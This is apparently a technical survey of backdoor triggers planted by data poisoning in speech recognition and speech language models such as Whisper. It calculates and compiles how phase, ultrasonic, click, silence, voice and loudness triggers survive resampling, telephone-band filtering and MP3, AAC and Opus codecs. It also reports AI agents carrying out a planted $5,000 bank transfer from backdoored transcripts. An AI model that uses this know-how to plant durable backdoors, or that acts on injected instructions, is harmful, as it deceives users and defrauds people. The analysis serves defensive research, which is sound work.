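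The delay also has to affect the same rows as it did in training. Moving the filter's centre from 4,000 hertz to 3,500 or 4,500 hertz reduced attack success to 0.90% and 1.50%, respectively. The attack worked across a broad range of centre frequencies when a new model was trained for each one, so it doesn't depend on 4,000 hertz specifically.

The triggered speech looks almost the same as the original in a mel spectrogram, where a lag of one frame in a few rows would be hard to see. The trigger also raised Whisper's word error rate on 1,000 clips only slightly, from 6.48% to 6.73%. Xiong and colleagues used Whisper only to transcribe, so whether a speech recognition model can learn this trigger remains untested.

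### What GDBack achieved before any filtering

Xiong and colleagues trained models to identify 251 speakers from each of two collections, LibriSpeech (read audiobooks) and VoxCeleb1 (interviews and other media). They used three-second clips, altered 5% of the training data and kept the same filter throughout. Besides ECAPA-TDNN, they attacked x-vector, an older model that also takes spectral features as input, and RawNet3, which takes waveforms.

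| Model | LibriSpeech: benign accuracy | LibriSpeech: attack success rate | VoxCeleb1: benign accuracy | VoxCeleb1: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89% | 99.70% | 74.24% | 94.66% |
| x-vector | 99.56% | 98.71% | 78.27% | 97.82% |
| RawNet3 | 99.33% | 94.89% | 81.36% | 96.24% |

Benign accuracy stayed within 1.54 percentage points of that of unpoisoned models. Attack success varied slightly with the target speaker, from 95.57% to 99.70% across five targets with ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech.

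Two earlier phase attacks were less consistent. PhaseBack, which writes fixed phase values into a few low frequencies, averaged 90.58% and fell to 65.34% in its worst combination. StealthPhase, which copies the phase of a reference recording into the higher frequencies, averaged 76.09%. These attacks may change the mel table through a different mechanism. They edit phase frame by frame, and overlapping frames with conflicting phases partly cancel when software adds them back into a waveform. Signal theory predicts that this cancellation changes the energy, but the comparison did not test for it.

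In tests by Xiong and colleagues, the silence trigger of Ye and colleagues succeeded 25.56% to 82.97% of the time, compared with more than 99% in its original paper. Xiong and colleagues kept each clip's length fixed instead of letting the trigger's zeros extend it, which could explain some of the difference.

Ordinary disturbances had little effect on GDBack's attack success on ECAPA-TDNN. It stayed at 99.6% or more when the volume was raised or lowered by a fifth, and when the clip was shifted by 80 milliseconds, which moves all rows by eight frames and preserves the lag between them. With background noise 20 decibels below the speech, attack success was 99.1% and benign accuracy was 81.7%. With strong echo that took 0.8 seconds to die away, they fell to 82.0% and 40.2%.

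The researchers also played 200 triggered clips per model from a smartphone to a computer one metre away. Attack success changed little on ECAPA-TDNN (100% to 96.5%) and x-vector (98.5% to 99.0%), but fell from 96% to 78% on RawNet3. They did not report results for clips without the trigger played the same way, so the share of successes due to false activations is unknown.

### After 8-kilohertz resampling and a 3.4-kilohertz filter

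Resampling to 8,000 samples per second removes everything above 4,000 hertz, which is the upper half of the band that GDBack delays most. A steep low-pass filter at 3,400 hertz removes the whole band. Attack success nevertheless remained high in most of the tests, all on LibriSpeech:

| Model | Processing | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | Least the trigger can have added (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
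| ECAPA-TDNN | Resampling to 8 kHz | 10.32% | 91.81% | 2 points |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Low-pass at 3.4 kHz | 13.59% | 98.92% | 13 points |
| x-vector | Resampling to 8 kHz | 9.98% | 78.40% | 0 points |
| x-vector | Low-pass at 3.4 kHz | 13.39% | 96.82% | 10 points |
| RawNet3 | Resampling to 8 kHz | 55.60% | 96.72% | 52 points |
| RawNet3 | Low-pass at 3.4 kHz | 94.13% | 98.21% | 92 points |

Because the control for false activation is missing, the last column subtracts the whole share of wrong answers from the attack success rate.

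ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector had benign accuracy of 10% to 14%, so they may have predicted the target by default, and their results are weak evidence about the trigger. Also, the delay never exceeds about 32 samples below 3,400 hertz, and in the earlier test ECAPA-TDNN did not respond at all to a filter with a delay of 33 samples at its centre. If the low-pass filter was steep, it therefore seems unlikely that the remaining part of the trigger activated the backdoor in 98.92% of clips.

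A gentle filter that weakened the band around 4,000 hertz without removing it would leave more of the trigger, because the logarithm would turn the weakening into a constant shift in those rows and the lag would remain. Xiong and colleagues describe the operation only as low-pass filtering at 3.4 kilohertz, so it is unclear whether their filter weakened the band or removed it.

The RawNet3 result is much stronger evidence. The model's benign accuracy stayed at 94.13% after the low-pass filter, so at least 92 of the 98 percentage points must come from the trigger. Something the model had learned to recognise therefore survived the filter, possibly the small delay below 3,400 hertz or a weakened remnant above that frequency.

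RawNet3 takes waveforms as input but soon converts them into its own table of frequency bands over time. *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition* (2022), which introduced the model, describes a first layer that normalises the waveform and a second that splits it into frequency bands with learned filters. The model then takes a logarithm and subtracts the mean. Because the filters are learned, they need not share the mel filters' widths or the usual 25-millisecond frames. Subtracting the mean may explain why RawNet3 coped with the low-pass filter, since it cancels a constant weakening of a band, just as it cancels a change in volume. It would not help where the filter had removed the band entirely.

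Slight random phase changes, whether from phase jitter or a random all-pass filter, reduced attack success by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any model, and benign accuracy stayed above 98%. However, reversing the particular delay that the model had learned did disable the backdoor.

### A click on its way through a speech language model

Mel feature extraction preserves a click more easily than a phase change because a click adds energy directly. A click raises many mel bands in a few frames, unlike a steady tone, which raises a few bands in every frame. The 220-millisecond typewriter click in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* spans about 24 frames by calculation.

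The researchers planted it in a speech language model. In this model, an audio encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, a small connector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. They tried four encoders. Whisper's encoder reads a log-mel spectrogram, while WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 read waveforms.

With Whisper's encoder, the click produced the planted sentence in 93.4% of transcriptions. It changed the predicted emotion in 99.4% of cases, the predicted gender in 96.3% and the predicted age in 90.1%. The transcription result is the clearest evidence that the click survives the mel table, because the model would almost never produce the planted sentence by chance. Reading the waveform instead, as wav2vec 2.0 does, gave no consistent advantage, with rates ranging from 93.9% for transcription down to 51.8% for age.

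In these attacks, the encoder was trained on poisoned data and could have learned to pass the click on. To test whether an encoder would do so without such training, the researchers froze a WavLM encoder trained only on clean data and trained the other two parts on poisoned data. The attack still succeeded 91.0% of the time in both transcription and emotion recognition, so an ordinary encoder evidently keeps enough of the click for later parts to learn it as a trigger.

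Freezing the connector as well, so that only the language model learned from poisoned data, reduced the rate to 57.1% for emotion and to zero for transcription. The emotion result is far above chance, so some trace of the click reached the language model, but not enough to replace a whole transcript.

The opposite arrangement reuses the encoder of a backdoored model with a connector and language model trained on clean data. The click still produced the attacker's emotion 63.5% of the time, but never the planted sentence. The new language model was never trained on the click paired with that sentence, so the sentence's absence doesn't show that the encoder lost the click.

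For transcription, the researchers repeated the click at random intervals of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. They say repetition is needed because a transcript depends on sound throughout the recording, and one click cannot change words far from it. For emotion recognition, where the model gives one answer for the whole clip, repetition lowered attack success by about 10%.

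## Which triggers survive resampling and telephone-band filtering?

Whether a trigger survives resampling depends mainly on which frequencies it uses. Phones and laptops usually record 44,100 or 48,000 samples per second, while most speech models take 16,000 and a conventional phone line carries 8,000. Software therefore has to lower the rate before the sound reaches the mel filters, and it has to remove all frequencies above half the new rate.

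### Filter first, then discard samples

To convert audio from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second, a good resampler uses a low-pass filter to remove everything above 8,000 hertz, then keeps every third sample.

Take a trigger that consists of a steady 21,000-hertz tone in a 48,000-sample recording. The filter removes the tone, and the model receives practically the same samples as if nobody had played it. Now suppose that the software skips the filter and simply keeps every third sample. The nth sample it keeps is

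cos(2π · 21000 · 3n / 48000) = cos(2π · 21000 · n / 16000) = cos(2π · 5000 · n / 16000).

The last step holds because 21,000 and 5,000 differ by exactly 16,000, so the two tones differ by one whole cycle per sample. The inaudible 21,000-hertz tone has become an audible 5,000-hertz tone at full strength, an effect called folding, or aliasing.

Folding preserves the tone's energy but moves it to different rows of the mel table. A model that learned the trigger at 21,000 hertz would probably not respond to it at 5,000. If the poisoned training files went through the same faulty resampler, the model would have learned the 5,000-hertz tone instead. An inaudible sound could then activate the backdoor even though the model never receives ultrasound.

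### How good is the filter?

The crudest improvement on keeping every third sample is to average each group of three. By calculation, this multiplies the 21,000-hertz tone by

(1 + 2 · cos(2π · 21000 / 48000)) / 3 ≈ −0.28,

so 28% of its amplitude remains. The tone still folds to 5,000 hertz and is only 11 decibels weaker.

A proper filter computes each output from a weighted sum of many neighbouring samples. Kaiser's formula, a standard estimate of filter length, gives about 240 samples (5 milliseconds) for a filter that keeps frequencies up to 7,000 hertz and weakens those from 8,000 upwards by 80 decibels. That would reduce even a tone as loud as the speech to about Whisper's floor. Such a filter needs little computing power on a modern machine, so a 21,000-hertz tone should get through only where the software resamples without a proper filter.

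Resampling from 44,100 to 16,000 hertz is more error-prone because the ratio is not a whole number, so the resampler has to estimate values between the existing samples. If it interpolates linearly and applies no other filter, the tone becomes two audible tones at 5,000 and 7,100 hertz, with calculated amplitudes of 44% and 37% of the original.

Frequencies just above the new limit are harder to remove than ultrasound. No filter drops from full strength to zero at a single frequency, so designers either start cutting below the limit and lose some speech or let through some sound just above it. A filter that cuts gradually from 7,500 to 8,500 hertz would pass a weakened 8,100-hertz tone, which then folds to 7,900 hertz.

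Published tests provide little evidence of how often resampling causes aliasing in practice. *CRAW* (2026), a paper on hidden audio watermarks, tests downsampling recordings to 16,000 or 8,000 samples per second and then upsampling them again, and it lists aliasing among the resulting artefacts. Papers on triggers tend not to describe the resampling filter. Xiong and colleagues, for example, specify only the new rate of 8,000 samples per second.

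Upsampling does not restore the lost frequencies. An upsampler computes the extra samples from the ones it has, so a recording that passed through a phone line at 8,000 samples per second still has nothing above 4,000 hertz after conversion to 16,000 samples per second. By calculation, 17 of Whisper's 80 mel filters then receive no sound. A poor upsampler can add false content above 4,000 hertz. If it repeats every sample, a 3,000-hertz tone gains a mirror image at 5,000 hertz that is only 3.5 decibels weaker. Because this image comes from the lower tone, it restores none of the original sound above 4,000 hertz.

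### Ultrasonic triggers need a high rate throughout

Koffas and colleagues kept the sampling rate at 44,100 hertz from the poisoned files through to the model's features. Their models recognised 10 or 30 single spoken words, and the 21,000-hertz tone was meant to make them output "off" or "on". They attacked two convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in the feature table, and an LSTM, a network that processes the frames in order.

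With 200 or more poisoned clips, a single 20-millisecond tone succeeded almost every time on both convolutional networks. Later experiments used only 80 poisoned clips to keep differences between triggers visible. That was 0.59% of the training data for ten words and 0.21% for thirty. Splitting a short tone into five pieces spread over the one-second clip helped considerably, and these triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time with less than 0.5% of the data poisoned. The LSTM was harder to attack, even with more poisoned clips. Benign accuracy hardly changed on the smaller convolutional network. The larger one lost the most, falling from 95.14% to 93.52% with 80 poisoned clips and thirty words.

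The set-up may have made the tone unusually easy to learn. The researchers had upsampled the speech files from 16,000 samples per second, so the files contained essentially nothing above 8,000 hertz. If the 40 mel bands they used for their features covered the full range up to 22,050 hertz, about ten bands were empty in every clean clip, and the tone appeared in the highest of those. Because the features use a logarithm, even a faint sound greatly changes the value of an empty band. Recordings made at 44,100 samples per second would contain breath noise, consonants and room sound above 8,000 hertz, so the attack might need a louder tone or more poisoned clips. Koffas and colleagues did not test this.

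The main limitation they acknowledge is that an inaudible trigger requires recordings with more than 40,000 samples per second, so the attack does not work on a system with a lower rate. They add that a low-pass filter could defeat it and that 16,000 is the preferred rate for speech recognition. They argue that the attack is practical because public transcription services accept higher rates. But a service can accept a 44,100-sample file and still convert it to a lower rate before passing it to the model, as Whisper's loader does. The 16,000 rate is also preferred in speaker identification research. Xiong and colleagues, for example, converted all their audio to it in 2026.

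The phone experiment is consistent with this. It showed that an ordinary laptop speaker can play the tone and a smartphone microphone can record it. The researchers had modified the app's feature extraction and installed their own poisoned model, so the app must have kept the high rate too. A standard 16,000-sample model on the same phone would not have received the tone.

A trace of the trigger could survive even a good low-pass filter. Koffas and colleagues noticed a slight click at the start of the tone when they played it loudly. An abrupt start briefly spreads some energy across all frequencies, and the filter keeps the part within the speech range. For a tone pasted into a 44,100-sample file, the calculated remnant peaks at about 1.5% of the tone's amplitude and lasts a fraction of a millisecond, so it is unlikely to activate a backdoor that learned the tone itself.

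Ultrasound can also reach a 16,000-sample model by another route. Microphones distort sound slightly, so their output contains a small amount of the squared input. When two tones arrive together, squaring produces their product:

cos(a) · cos(b) = ½ · cos(a − b) + ½ · cos(a + b).

Distortion inside the microphone would produce a faint 1,000-hertz tone from tones of 25,000 and 26,000 hertz. This happens before sampling, so every later filter processes the new tone like ordinary sound. Koffas and colleagues mention this distortion but deliberately did not use it, so their results don't cover triggers that do.

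Wang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for an "ultrasonic" trigger on two datasets recorded at 16,000 samples per second. Files at that rate cannot hold ultrasound, so either the files were upsampled first, as in the earlier attack, or the trigger reached the model at a lower frequency. Their detector, which applies resampling and low-pass filtering among other distortions, separated recordings with this trigger from clean ones almost perfectly. However, an older detector that only mixes the recording with other speech did nearly as well, so the result does not show that resampling removed the trigger.

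### Two phase triggers at opposite ends of the spectrum

PhaseBack and StealthPhase, the two earlier phase attacks that Xiong and colleagues reproduced, both change phase only in selected frequency bins. Their published settings are enough to calculate which filters should remove them. Both use a 512-point Fourier transform on audio with 16,000 samples per second, so the bins are

16000 / 512 = 31.25 hertz apart.

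PhaseBack writes a fixed phase value into bins 1 to 5, which lie between 31 and 156 hertz. Cutting the recording into frames spreads the change slightly, and with a common type of window as long as the transform, it would extend about two bins further, to roughly 220 hertz. The entire change therefore lies below the traditional telephone band, which runs from 300 to 3,400 hertz. Resampling alone would not harm the trigger, since even a rate of 8,000 samples per second preserves these low frequencies.

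*Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023), which introduced PhaseBack, points out that changing a few frequencies alters the waveform over its whole length, and argues that this makes the attack more effective. This probably does help the model learn the trigger, but it doesn't protect the trigger from a band filter, because the change is still confined to those few frequencies.

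StealthPhase replaces the phase of the highest 150 of the 257 bins in a 512-point transform (bins 107 to 256, counting from 0). The bins are 31.25 hertz apart, so the altered ones run from about 3,344 to 8,000 hertz. Only two of them lie below 3,400 hertz, the top of the telephone band, and 21 lie below 4,000 hertz, the limit for a recording sampled at 8,000 hertz.

The following table gives predictions for steep filters, calculated from the published settings. The first column of outcomes assumes that the resampler filters properly.

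| Trigger | Where it changes the signal | 16,000 samples per second | 8,000 samples per second | 300–3,400 hertz band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | 21,000 hertz | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| PhaseBack | 31–156 hertz | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| StealthPhase | 3,344–8,000 hertz | Kept | 21 of 150 bins kept | 2 of 150 bins kept |

Real filters often cut off less sharply. A fourth-order Butterworth filter, a common design, with its lower edge at 300 hertz would weaken a 31-hertz component by about 79 decibels but a 156-hertz component by only 23. Weakening a component does not erase its phase, so the top of PhaseBack's range might remain detectable in a quiet recording, though noise would probably cover it on a noisy line. At the upper edge, the same design would weaken sound at 4,000 hertz by only about 7 decibels, which would leave StealthPhase largely usable at 16,000 samples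 per second. But an actual phone line also samples at 8,000, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz regardless of the filter.

Xiong and colleagues tested filtering only on their own trigger, not on PhaseBack or StealthPhase. They cite the 2025 paper that introduced StealthPhase for the point that filtering, resampling, quantisation (storing each sample with fewer digits) and compression can disrupt triggers but may also harm recognition of normal speech. This is consistent with the direction of the calculation but doesn't establish any particular success rate.

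A direct test of the predictions would need filtered clips without the trigger as a control. A PhaseBack model might identify filtered speech as the target speaker even without the trigger, so its attack success rate could stay high after the filter has removed every frequency bin the trigger altered.

Triggers carried by timing should survive all of these filters. Speaking 20% slower changes the length of every sound, and a band filter does not alter those lengths. Slow changes in a clip's volume also remain, because they affect all frequencies equally. The silence trigger of Ye and colleagues shrinks from 600 zeros to 300 at 8,000 samples per second, but it still lasts 37.5 milliseconds. The filter would only blur its edges by a few milliseconds. These are predictions from signal theory about whether the trigger survives, and the model may still handle filtered speech badly.

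### A voice through the telephone band

When the trigger is a speaker's voice, it spreads over the whole speech range, so no band filter removes it completely. Krčo and colleagues provide the best measurement of how telephone-band filtering affects such a trigger. Their backdoor makes a speech recognition model replace the transcript when a particular person speaks.

They trained the backdoor in two phases. In the first, the model learned to transcribe speech while a temporary extra layer learned to name the speaker, with

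total loss = transcription loss + 0.3 · speaker loss.

The second term in the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, pushes the model to represent who is speaking, which training on transcription alone does little to encourage. After discarding the extra layer, the researchers trained the model further on clips of the target with the transcript "I am hacked" and on clips of other people with normal transcripts. The main target was the actress Judi Dench, and 18 of the 20 minutes of her voice in the training data were synthetic. The test clips were all real and came from other recording sessions.

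The researchers trained three medium-sized Whisper models from different random starts and tested each on 190 clips of the target speaker and 80 clips of other speakers, with and without processing. The next paragraph explains how the last column below was calculated.

| Processing of the test clips | Attack success rate (mean ± standard deviation) | False activation rate | Success of the three models (calculated) |
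|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 1.7% | About 74%, two above 96% |
| Noise 10 decibels below the speech | 81.4% ± 27.7 | 2.1% | About 50%, two above 94% |
| Echo that dies away in 0.3 seconds | 83.5% ± 25.4 | 1.3% | About 54%, two above 96% |
| Telephone band, 300–3,400 hertz | 53.2% ± 49.0 | 0.0% | At most about 2%, 57–63%, at least 96% |

Because there are only three models and each success rate must lie between 0% and 100%, the mean and standard deviation almost determine the individual rates. For the telephone band, 0%, 63% and 97% fit the published figures, and any other combination that fits is similar. The filter therefore almost completely disabled the backdoor in one model and barely affected it in another. Success fell from 90% to 53% on average, but that average is a poor guide to how well the backdoor survives in any one model.

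Noise and echo produced a different pattern, with one weak model and two that were nearly unaffected. The weak model may well be the same each time, and it may also be the one that failed in the telephone band, but this can't be confirmed from the published averages. If it is the same model throughout, its results on clean recordings gave some warning, because its backdoor already missed a quarter of the target's clips.

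The false activation rates fit only one pattern, in which a single model produced all the false activations in each condition. By this reconstruction, it produced the planted phrase for 4 of the 80 clips without processing, 5 with noise, 3 with echo and none in the telephone band. Since the counts change with the processing, the other speakers' clips evidently were processed too, although the description mentions only the target's. The telephone test therefore has a control that most filter tests lack, because it includes other speakers' clips passed through the same filter. None of those clips triggered the phrase, so the successes don't look like a default answer, and correcting for false activations leaves the 53.2% success rate unchanged.

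### Why the telephone band hurts a voice trigger

Krčo and colleagues suggest that some of the cues the backdoor relies on lie outside the telephone band. By calculation, 7 of Whisper's 80 mel filters lie entirely below 300 hertz and 21 entirely above 3,400, so telephone-band filtering removes the content of more than a third of the rows in its input.

The upper rows seem more likely to matter. Frequencies below 300 hertz carry the fundamental pitch of most voices, but pitch also sets the spacing of the higher harmonics, so people can still tell a high voice from a low one on the phone. No similar cue replaces the detail lost above 3,400 hertz. *SceneGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting voices with added background noise, measured how closely processed recordings still matched the original speaker. The similarity score fell to 0.704 after low-pass filtering and 0.688 after downsampling, but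 only slightly after MP3 compression. The paper attributes the loss to missing high-frequency detail. Its recordings contained protective noise, so this is only indirect evidence about ordinary speech. Testing the backdoor with only one end of the band removed at a time would show which end matters more.

A second explanation, compatible with the first, is that the models learned the target's voice from full-band recordings, so nothing in their training linked a telephone version of it to the planted phrase. The three models may, by chance, rely on different parts of the spectrum, which would explain why the same filter affected them so differently.

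An experiment with voice anonymisation supports this explanation. One method shifts the resonances that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. It reduced attack success in Whisper to 7.3% for the actor Dev Patel and 3.4% for the actress Naomi Watts. When the researchers added anonymised clips of the target to the training data, success on anonymised speech rose to 74.0% and 99.1%, so the processed speech still carried enough of the person's identity for a model to learn. They did not test this with telephone-band clips, but a telephone filter alters a voice much less than anonymisation does, so an attacker who expects phone calls could probably recover much of the lost success by training on filtered clips.

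Backdoors triggered by other actors' voices may work less well than the one triggered by Judi Dench's. On unprocessed recordings of four other actors, mean success was between 49.9% and 67.7%, and the researchers did not test these backdoors in the telephone band. Telephone filtering could also make false activations more common by removing detail that distinguishes one speaker from another. Even at full bandwidth, the voices closest to Naomi Watts's set off her backdoor in 10.9% of clips. The telephone test produced no false activations, but it did not include the most similar voices, which the researchers tested separately and without the filter.

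The planted phrase was also the easiest kind of output to learn. In another version, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to its transcripts of the target's speech. At full bandwidth, it did this for 93.2% of the target's clips. In a simulated bank, AI agents that received these transcripts carried out the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of the cases tested, depending on the agent. This version has not been tested on telephone-band audio, although a bank's phone line is an obvious place for such an attack. A bank might also remove the backdoor by accident if it fine-tuned the model on its own clean recordings. Further training on ordinary speech reduced the success rate of the fixed-phrase version in Whisper to 2.3% or less for both targets tested.

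## What do MP3, AAC and Opus remove from a trigger?

MP3, AAC and Opus save space mainly by discarding sound that a listener would not hear. An attacker usually wants a trigger that people do not notice, so these codecs may well discard it. A telephone filter removes only sound outside a fixed band, but these codecs also remove sound inside that band, and what they remove changes from moment to moment. MP3 and AAC are common formats for music and uploaded recordings, while Opus is used for voice messages and many internet calls.

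### From blocks to rounded coefficients

MP3, AAC and part of Opus use transform coding, which works like this:

1. The encoder cuts the recording into overlapping blocks. MP3 normally advances by 576 samples at a time and AAC by 1,024. At 44,100 samples per second, that is 13 and 23 milliseconds.
2. It converts each block into coefficients, numbers that describe how much of each frequency the block contains. With N new samples per block and a window w that fades the edges, X(k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(n) · cos[(π/N) · (n + ½ + N/2) · (k + ½)], for n from 0 to 2N − 1. MP3 gets to its coefficients in two stages, with a similar result.
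3. It estimates the masking threshold, the level below which a listener should not notice an error. A loud sound makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds of similar frequency, both while it lasts and for a short time before and after.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size Δ and rounds: q(k) = round(X(k)/Δ). The steps are larger where the masking threshold is higher. (MP3 and AAC also round large coefficients somewhat more coarsely than small ones.)
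5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. If they take up more space than the bitrate allows, it increases the steps, even if the errors then become audible.

The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and rejoins the blocks. The coefficients of overlapping blocks determine the whole waveform, including its phase, unlike the energies in a mel table. Transform coding therefore damages phase only where it rounds the coefficients coarsely.

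### A quiet tone under a vowel

Suppose the tone that opens the server-room door lies in the middle of the speech range, and an employee is speaking a long vowel. The numbers in this example are invented. In the tone's frequency band, the vowel's coefficients are about 100 units and the tone adds 1, which makes it 40 decibels quieter. The encoder estimates that errors of 10 units, 20 decibels below the vowel, will go unnoticed. Rounding to a step Δ produces a typical error of Δ/√12, so the encoder can use a step of

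Δ = 10 · √12 ≈ 35.

The encoder stores a coefficient of 100 as round(100/35) = 3, which the decoder turns into 105. The tone raises the coefficient to 101, which the encoder also stores as 3, so the decoder again outputs 105.

The tone changes the stored number only when a coefficient lies within 1 unit of a rounding boundary, about one time in 35. The decoded value then jumps by 35 units. Averaged over many coefficients, the tone still contributes 1 unit, but the rounding errors are ten times larger than that. This removes little that the model could use, because a faint tone affects the mel table mainly in pauses.

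Masking lasts only a tenth or two of a second after the vowel ends, and the encoder then needs much smaller steps. With a step of 0.5, it stores the tone as 2, and the decoder restores it exactly. If the bitrate is so low that the step stays above 2, the tone rounds to zero and disappears.

Encoders also discard sounds that are too quiet to hear even in silence, which requires them to assume a playback volume. If the loudest speech plays at 70 decibels, the tones used by Zhai and colleagues, which are 45 decibels quieter, play at about 25 decibels. A person with good hearing can detect a tone at that level in a silent room if its pitch is in the middle of the speech range. A codec with enough bits should therefore keep such tones between words, even though it loses them under the vowels.

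### Cut-offs and delays

Encoders remove the highest frequencies to save bits for the rest. LAME, a widely used MP3 encoder, by default cuts stereo recordings at about 17,000 hertz at 128 kilobits per second (kbps) and slightly above 20,000 hertz at 320 kbps. Opus removes everything above 20,000 hertz. The 21,000-hertz tone of Koffas and colleagues would therefore disappear in both formats, even if every other step kept a rate of 44,100 samples per second. AAC's limit depends on the encoder and its settings.

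At low bitrates, the cutoff falls within the speech range. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* puts it at about 4,000 hertz for Opus at 16 kbps, close to the upper limit of a phone line. HE-AAC, a variant of AAC for low bitrates, stores only the lower part of the spectrum and rebuilds the upper part from a copy of the lower part and a rough description of the original, so a trigger in the upper part would be replaced by a different sound.

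Encoding also delays the sound, because each block overlaps with the next. LAME and a standard decoder together add 1,105 samples, which is 25 milliseconds at 44,100 samples per second and 69 milliseconds at 16,000. Some players read the delay from the file and trim it, but others don't.

A shift should matter little to a trigger that affects the whole recording or that the model learned at many positions. The phase trigger of Xiong and colleagues survived an 80-millisecond shift, but 80 milliseconds is a whole number of frame steps. A 69-millisecond shift would be a slightly harder test because it would cut the speech into frames at different points.

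A trigger made of inserted silence is more vulnerable to compression. An encoder fills its last block with zeros, and if the decoder doesn't trim them, every compressed recording ends in silence, with or without a trigger. At 16,000 samples per second, this padding can be about as long as the 600 zeros that Ye and colleagues used as their trigger. A backdoored model might then output the target for ordinary MP3 files, and without clean compressed clips in the test, this would look as if the trigger had survived. Rounding errors also spread across a whole block, which in MP3 spans about 1,152 samples including the overlap, so some noise from the last word would leak into the trigger's silence.

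### Two codecs inside Opus

Opus contains a speech layer, SILK, and a transform codec, CELT. SILK uses linear prediction, which means it predicts each sample from earlier ones and stores the corrections. The standard encoder uses SILK alone for speech at low bitrates, and CELT alone for music and at high bitrates. In between, a hybrid mode encodes frequencies up to 8,000 hertz with SILK and higher ones with CELT. A model that takes 16,000 samples per second only receives frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, so in hybrid mode all of its input has been through SILK. Opus can therefore process the same trigger differently depending on the bitrate and on whether the encoder classifies the recording as speech or music.

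CELT stores the total energy of each frequency band separately and uses the remaining bits for the detail within the band. If no bits remain for a band, the decoder fills it with noise or a copy of lower frequencies, scaled to the stored energy. One of these bands runs from 6,800 to 8,000 hertz. If that band is otherwise quiet, a faint 7,000-hertz tone could come out as a hiss with the same total energy spread across the band. By calculation, the hiss would cover four or five rows of Whisper's 80-row mel table, compared with one or two for the tone. A model that learned the tone may not respond to the hiss.

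### Expected losses by trigger

The following expectations come from how the codecs work, not from measurements. "Enough bits" means the encoder can keep its rounding errors below the masking threshold.

| Trigger | With enough bits | At very low bitrates |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | Removed by Opus and usually by MP3 | Removed |
| Faint tone in the speech range | Lost under loud speech, kept in pauses | Mostly lost |
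| Click, siren or other audible sound | Kept | Kept with less high-frequency detail |
| Inserted silence | Kept, with some noise and possibly extra silence | Kept with more noise |
| Phase filter around 4,000 hertz | Probably kept | Weakened or removed |
| Change of speed, or a slow rise and fall in volume | Kept | Kept |
| Speaker's own voice | Kept | Partly kept, as in the telephone band |

The phase filter is the least certain case, because its delay survives only if the codec rounds finely around 4,000 hertz. StealthPhase is more vulnerable because it mostly alters higher frequencies, where codecs use fewer bits.

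MP3 had a small effect in the SceneGuard tests, which gives some indirect support to the expectation for voices. Krčo and colleagues tested their voice trigger against three distortions, none of which was a codec.

### Codec tests in the backdoor literature

Papers on audio triggers seldom report a codec test. Xiong and colleagues tried four kinds of preprocessing, none of them a codec. *CBA* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor designed for compressed audio, but the compression itself creates the trigger.

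Some papers claim resistance to compression without testing it. *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents two triggers that slowly vary a recording's loudness or frequency. It claims that such patterns strongly resist distortion and compression, citing a 1931 article on radio modulation. Its experiments test the triggers against further training, pruning (removing parts of the network), a detector and playback through a loudspeaker, but not against any codec.

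The claim is plausible all the same. From the range and number of cycles that Cai and colleagues give, their loudness trigger multiplies the speech by

A(t) = 1.15 + 0.85 · sin(2π · 3t/T),

where T is the length of the clip. In a three-second clip, the volume rises and falls once a second, with a calculated 16.5 decibels between the extremes. A codec that flattened such large swings would sound wrong to any listener, and each swing lasts for dozens of blocks.

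The frequency trigger may survive for the same reason. The paper describes it as multiplying the waveform by a sine wave whose frequency varies between 1 and 4 hertz. If the trigger does nothing else, the speech fades out and returns about five times a second on average, so it is also a pattern of loudness.

When Cai and colleagues played their triggers in a room, attack success averaged 83% for the frequency trigger and 81% for the loudness trigger. A room adds echo and noise but does not selectively discard masked sounds, so this test doesn't show whether the triggers would survive a codec.

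The same limitation applies to *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026), which used everyday sounds such as a siren or a barking dog as triggers. Its backdoor ruins the output instead of producing one the attacker chose. With the siren, the word error rate was 99.88% on digital files and 80.71% after playback from a loudspeaker one metre away. An unpoisoned model had an error rate of 25.11% on the same kind of recording, so the backdoor caused most of the errors. In the room test, the siren was about as loud as the speech, and a codec has to preserve a sound that is so easy to hear.

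Yun and colleagues also trained a backdoor to respond to a beep followed by a bark. The word error rate was 81.9% with the sounds in that order and 12.5% in the reverse order. Codecs preserve the order of audible sounds, so this trigger should survive them too.

In *Bloodroot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied a 3,800-hertz low-pass filter to clips containing triggers, which resembles one step in low-bitrate encoding. They had poisoned 1% of the training data for a model that recognises ten command words. Some of their triggers were audio watermarks, faint signals that a matching detector can still find after compression.

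| Trigger | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 95.09% | 44.58% |
| Watermark adjusted for use as a trigger | 93.85% | 53.49% |
| Ultrasonic pulse | 97.26% | 1.28% |
| Pitch change with an added sound | 92.62% | 9.52% |
| Audio effects that change the style | 90.52% | 5.14% |

The last two rows show that audible triggers don't always survive. Both triggers change the speech audibly, but the filter reduced their success rates to at most 10%, the rate expected from random guessing. The models may have relied on the triggers' high-frequency parts, even though other parts remained. Or they may have handled filtered speech badly and defaulted to a different word. Benign accuracy after filtering would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

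The watermarks resisted compression best, but that resistance depends on both the watermark and its own detector. A speech model trained on poisoned clips may instead learn to recognise a part of the signal that a codec removes.

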